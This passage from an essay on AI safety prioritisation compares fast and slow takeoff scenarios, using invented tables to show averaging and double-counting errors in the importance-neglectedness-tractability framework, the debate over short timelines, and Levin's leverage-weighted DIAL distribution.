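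|---|---|---|
| Work out each case, then average | (0.1 ÷ 1 + 1 ÷ 100) ÷ 2 | 0.055 |
| Average tractability × average of one over the total | 0.55 × 0.505 | 0.278 |
| Average tractability ÷ average total | 0.55 ÷ 50.5 | 0.011 |

Only the first method is correct. The second overstates the value five-fold because it includes cases that combine high tractability with low total work, which never occur together. The third understates it five-fold. Correcting the third method by averaging one over total work, while still treating tractability as independent, therefore turns an estimate that is five times too low into one that is five times too high.

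People who think tractability is similar in all plausible cases can safely keep multiplying the averages, because the error is then small. The largest factor by which this can overstate the value is the average tractability divided by the lowest, which is 5.5 here. If tractability were 0.8 in one case and 1.2 in the other, the overstatement could not exceed 25 percent.

Cotton-Barratt warns about a related mistake, averaging the ratio between two values instead of taking the ratio of their averages. Suppose work on fast takeoff is worth 10 and work on slow takeoff 1, or the other way round, with equal probability. The ratio of fast to slow is then 10 or 0.1, which averages about 5, so fast looks five times better. But the ratio of slow to fast also averages about 5. Comparing the average values correctly shows that the two are equal, at 5.5 each.

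### Changing the speed of takeoff

Cotton-Barratt and Ord advised researchers to focus on fast takeoffs, but they also concluded that people with any influence over takeoff speed should generally push for a slow one. Their main reason was that a slow takeoff would attract more safety work. It might also keep the distribution of power closer to what it is now and make the outcome less dependent on any single AI, though they weren't sure that having many powerful actors would be good overall. In 2014 they thought the safety community had perhaps given too little weight to slowing takeoff.

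Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave the example of neuromorphic AI, which is modelled on the brain. It would probably be harder to understand and control than AI with a clearer design, so people concerned about safety had argued against it. It would be especially bad to have in a fast takeoff. But an AI that is hard to understand may also be worse at redesigning itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore thought people should perhaps prefer the neuromorphic approach.

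Invented numbers show how this could be right:

| Design | Chance of fast takeoff | Risk if fast | Risk if slow | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 50% | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Neuromorphic | 10% | 80% | 30% | 35% |

Neuromorphic AI is more dangerous in both takeoffs but safer overall. Anyone who compared the designs within each takeoff would choose the wrong one.

The reason is clear from the formula for the overall chance of success, where p is the probability of a fast takeoff:

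chance of success = p × chance if fast + (1 − p) × chance if slow

Work can raise the chance of success in a fast or slow takeoff, or it can change p, the probability that takeoff is fast. Scores that assume a particular takeoff leave out the value of changing p. Suppose the chance of success is 40 percent in a fast takeoff and 80 percent in a slow one, and p is 20 percent. Lowering p by one percentage point raises the overall chance of success by 0.4 points. To do as much good, research on fast takeoff would have to raise the chance of success in a fast takeoff from 40 to 42 percent.

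Research on fast takeoff can also change p by accident. Cotton-Barratt and Ord worried that publicising the power of AI that repeatedly improves itself (recursive self-improvement) might encourage developers to build it. In the example above, a warning that raises the chance of success in a fast takeoff by one point does no good overall if it also raises p by half a point. They therefore warned against assuming a fast takeoff when choosing a broad strategy.

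### Whether starting sooner would slow takeoff down

The most disputed proposal for slowing takeoff is to build powerful AI sooner. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that many people at the company thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. The 2023 essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, by two people outside OpenAI, reconstructs the argument for this view, though neither writer fully accepts it.

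The essay grants that a slow takeoff after a long timeline would be even better, but argues that waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely. Coordination was easier when only a few companies, all Western and mostly concerned about safety, were building the most advanced AI. Waiting could also increase the "compute overhang", the spare computing power that developers could suddenly put to use. For example, a ban on large training runs would let chips accumulate until it ended. Time during takeoff may also be more valuable than time before it, because researchers can study powerful systems and governments can respond to them. If so, people should accept a shorter timeline in exchange for a longer takeoff.

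Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on how much time is gained and lost, and how valuable that time is. A commenter on the essay guessed that pausing AI would gain about six months now and lose three months later. With those numbers, a pause is worthwhile if time during takeoff is less than twice as valuable as time before it. Another comment estimated that time during takeoff is ten times as valuable for alignment research. In that case, the three lost months would be worth thirty months now, far more than the six gained.

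One objection was that companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. They can develop AI sooner and still get a fast takeoff. A comment on the essay compared two worlds. If the technology allows a fast takeoff and alignment is hard, acceleration lowers the chance of survival from 1 percent to 0. If overhang matters a lot and alignment is only "tricky", acceleration raises it from 5 percent to 50. If both worlds are equally likely, the chance of survival is 25 percent with acceleration and 3 percent with restraint.

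Nearly all of this advantage comes from the guess that acceleration would add 45 points in the second world. If acceleration instead reduced survival there from 50 to 45 percent because companies had less time to prepare, restraint would be better in both worlds. Governments might also be able to prevent an overhang without bringing AI forward. A commenter pointed out that chip production depends on a fragile international supply chain, so a few participants could slow it for everyone. The argument about coordination is also weaker if competitors have multiplied since 2023.

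The claim that people can affect takeoff speed is therefore better supported than the claim that they should do so by hurrying AI development. Any estimate of the benefit of hurrying should subtract the harm from having less time to prepare. It should also account for when the extra time comes, since a year gained just before AI becomes dangerous is probably worth more than one gained earlier in the takeoff.

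### Rewarding early AI and fast takeoff twice

Takeoff speed and timelines both depend partly on how fast AI's inputs grow. Davidson's 2023 model originally put full automation of the economy around 2040. According to *Takeoff speeds update*, this moved to about 2030 because of newer evidence that AI's inputs were growing five times faster than the model had assumed. Faster growth in inputs would also shorten the takeoff. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as AI able to do 20 percent of them. Crossing that gap takes four years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and two if it grows a hundredfold.

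Other causes shorten timelines but slow takeoff, or do the reverse. In Davidson's model, AI that can do some research tasks speeds up further progress and so shortens timelines. If the compute gap between partial and full automation were only a hundredfold, and full automation needed the same amount of compute as before, AI would start helping later. Full automation would then arrive later, but takeoff would be faster. A commenter on the essay about OpenAI's strategy similarly argued that a slow takeoff tends to mean a shorter timeline because AI tools speed up research along the way. Forethought, by contrast, expects AI that arrives later to take off more slowly.

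If early AI and fast takeoff do tend to occur together, it is easy to count the same scenario twice in a project's favor. In the invented example below, people do 10 units of safety work before takeoff if AI is early and 40 if it is late. A slow takeoff adds 90 units and a fast one adds none. The last column is the probability, in percent, divided by total work.

| Scenario | Probability | Total work | Value of an extra unit |
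|---|---|---|---|
| Early and fast | 30% | 10 | 3.00 |
| Early and slow | 10% | 100 | 0.10 |
| Late and fast | 10% | 40 | 0.25 |
| Late and slow | 50% | 130 | 0.38 |

Early AI accounts for 3.10 of the value and fast takeoff for 3.25. A project that helps whenever AI is early or takeoff is fast is worth only 3.35, because both figures include the 3.00 in the first row. Adding them gives 6.35, which counts that 3.00 twice.

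Treating early AI and fast takeoff as independent creates the opposite error. Each has a 40 percent chance in the table, so multiplying the two probabilities gives a 16 percent chance of both, about half the actual 30 percent. The value of an extra unit in that scenario would then be 1.60 instead of 3.00.

A project can get two bonuses if they rest on different reasons. Work on short timelines may be easier to target, as Levin's post on Multiplier also argues, and that advantage applies to early AI even if takeoff is slow. A fast takeoff could deserve a separate bonus because few people would have time to join the work once takeoff began. But a project should not get one bonus because little work will precede early AI and another because total work will be small in a fast takeoff, unless the estimates count the two amounts of work separately.

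### Judging projects instead of scenarios

Effective Altruism Concepts' *Importance, neglectedness, tractability* calls the three factors an informal framework for selecting focus areas. After choosing an area, people usually fund or work on projects, and a weak area can contain a very good project. Cotton-Barratt's models also estimate only the broad value of different areas. He says people should also estimate the leverage of each particular opportunity when comparing them.

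Levin argued in *tlevin's Quick takes* in March 2025 that a funder who can estimate what another million dollars would achieve doesn't need to calculate neglectedness, which he called "just a heuristic for tractability". The amount already spent on a problem is evidence of whether people have tried its best solutions, and he allowed that this evidence might help someone scan thousands of possible problems. Otherwise, he thought people should look directly at importance and at how much progress extra resources would make.

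Direct estimates also avoid assuming diminishing returns. If a shutdown team needs at least ten people to respond at any hour, hiring the tenth may do more good than hiring the first nine, even though the team is less neglected by then. The funder also only has to value the difference the team would make, not the solution of every problem in a slow takeoff.

But direct estimates are difficult for research with no track record. Scoring the factors is still a reasonable way to make a first list of projects, as long as people do not treat the product of the scores as precise.

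For the projects on that list, people can estimate the value in each combined scenario and add the results. Suppose a funder is choosing between an emergency monitoring tool and a training programme for researchers. Using the values in the previous table, and invented figures for how many useful units of work each project produces per unit spent, the comparison is:

| Scenario | Useful work, tool | Value, tool | Useful work, training | Value, training |
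|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early and fast | 1 | 3.00 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Early and slow | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Late and fast | 0.3 | 0.08 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Late and slow | 0.3 | 0.12 | 6 | 2.31 |
| Total | | 3.3 | | 3.5 |

The projects are about equally good, but for different reasons. The tool gets most of its value from one scenario that would otherwise receive very little work, while the training programme benefits from having time to produce researchers.

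If the probability of an early, fast takeoff rises from 30 to 40 percent, and that of a late, slow one falls from 50 to 40, the tool is worth 4.3 and the training programme 3.1. But inputs that depend on the same belief should be changed together, because changing only one can give the wrong ranking. Someone who expects an early, fast takeoff because AI will rapidly redesign itself should also doubt that a tool made for today's AI will keep working. If the tool is only half as useful in that scenario, its value falls to 2.3, and the training programme is better again.

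Models that forecast both when powerful AI arrives and how fast takeoff follows could supply some of the probabilities. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) covers both. If someone runs such a model many times with different assumptions, each run gives an arrival date and a takeoff length. The share of runs that fall in each row then estimates that row's probability without assuming that date and length are independent. These estimates still depend on the model, so it is worth checking whether a differently built model would change the choice of project.

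### When the important decisions will be made

People debating AI often ask, "timelines to what?" In his 2026 post, Levin suggests that the default answer should be when people will make the most important decisions about AI, rather than when AI reaches some level of ability. Those decisions are spread over many years, and some come after the milestones people usually forecast. Greenblatt's estimates, for instance, put 40 percent of these decisions more than five years after his median date for full automation of AI research.

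Adding the leverage weights described earlier gives what Levin calls the DIAL distribution, for "Decision Importance, Adjusted for Leverage". His example of a two-year master's degree starts with a single arrival date. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, starting work in January 2027 gives a seven-year career, while taking the degree first gives five years that are each 40 percent more productive, so the two options tie. Spreading the arrival date over several periods puts the degree slightly ahead. Weighting by important decisions widens that lead, but adding the leverage weights puts starting work immediately ahead.

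The same method can apply to takeoff. In an invented example, people make 80 percent of the important decisions before a fast takeoff, but only 20 percent before a slow one. If a fast takeoff has a 20 percent chance, the expected share of decisions made before takeoff is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 32 percent. Half of that comes from slow takeoffs. If a person has three times as much leverage over decisions made before takeoff as over later ones, weighting by leverage raises the share to 59 percent. That person should give most of their attention to decisions before takeoff, even though a slow takeoff is four times as likely as a fast one.

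Estimating the leverage of a decision can be more useful than choosing between fast and slow takeoff, because one decision may matter in both. A rule that lets governments inspect AI companies could help them stop a sudden takeoff or manage a gradual one. People who estimate leverage as a whole also avoid multiplying separate scores for neglectedness and tractability, but they still need to explain what the leverage figure includes. If they call a decision important because few other people will try to influence it, and then give it high leverage for the same reason, they have counted neglectedness twice.

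The method also needs a separate estimate for work that changes when decisions happen. Delaying a dangerous step by a year could move important decisions into a period when people are better prepared, but someone who only divides their effort according to the original dates would miss this benefit.
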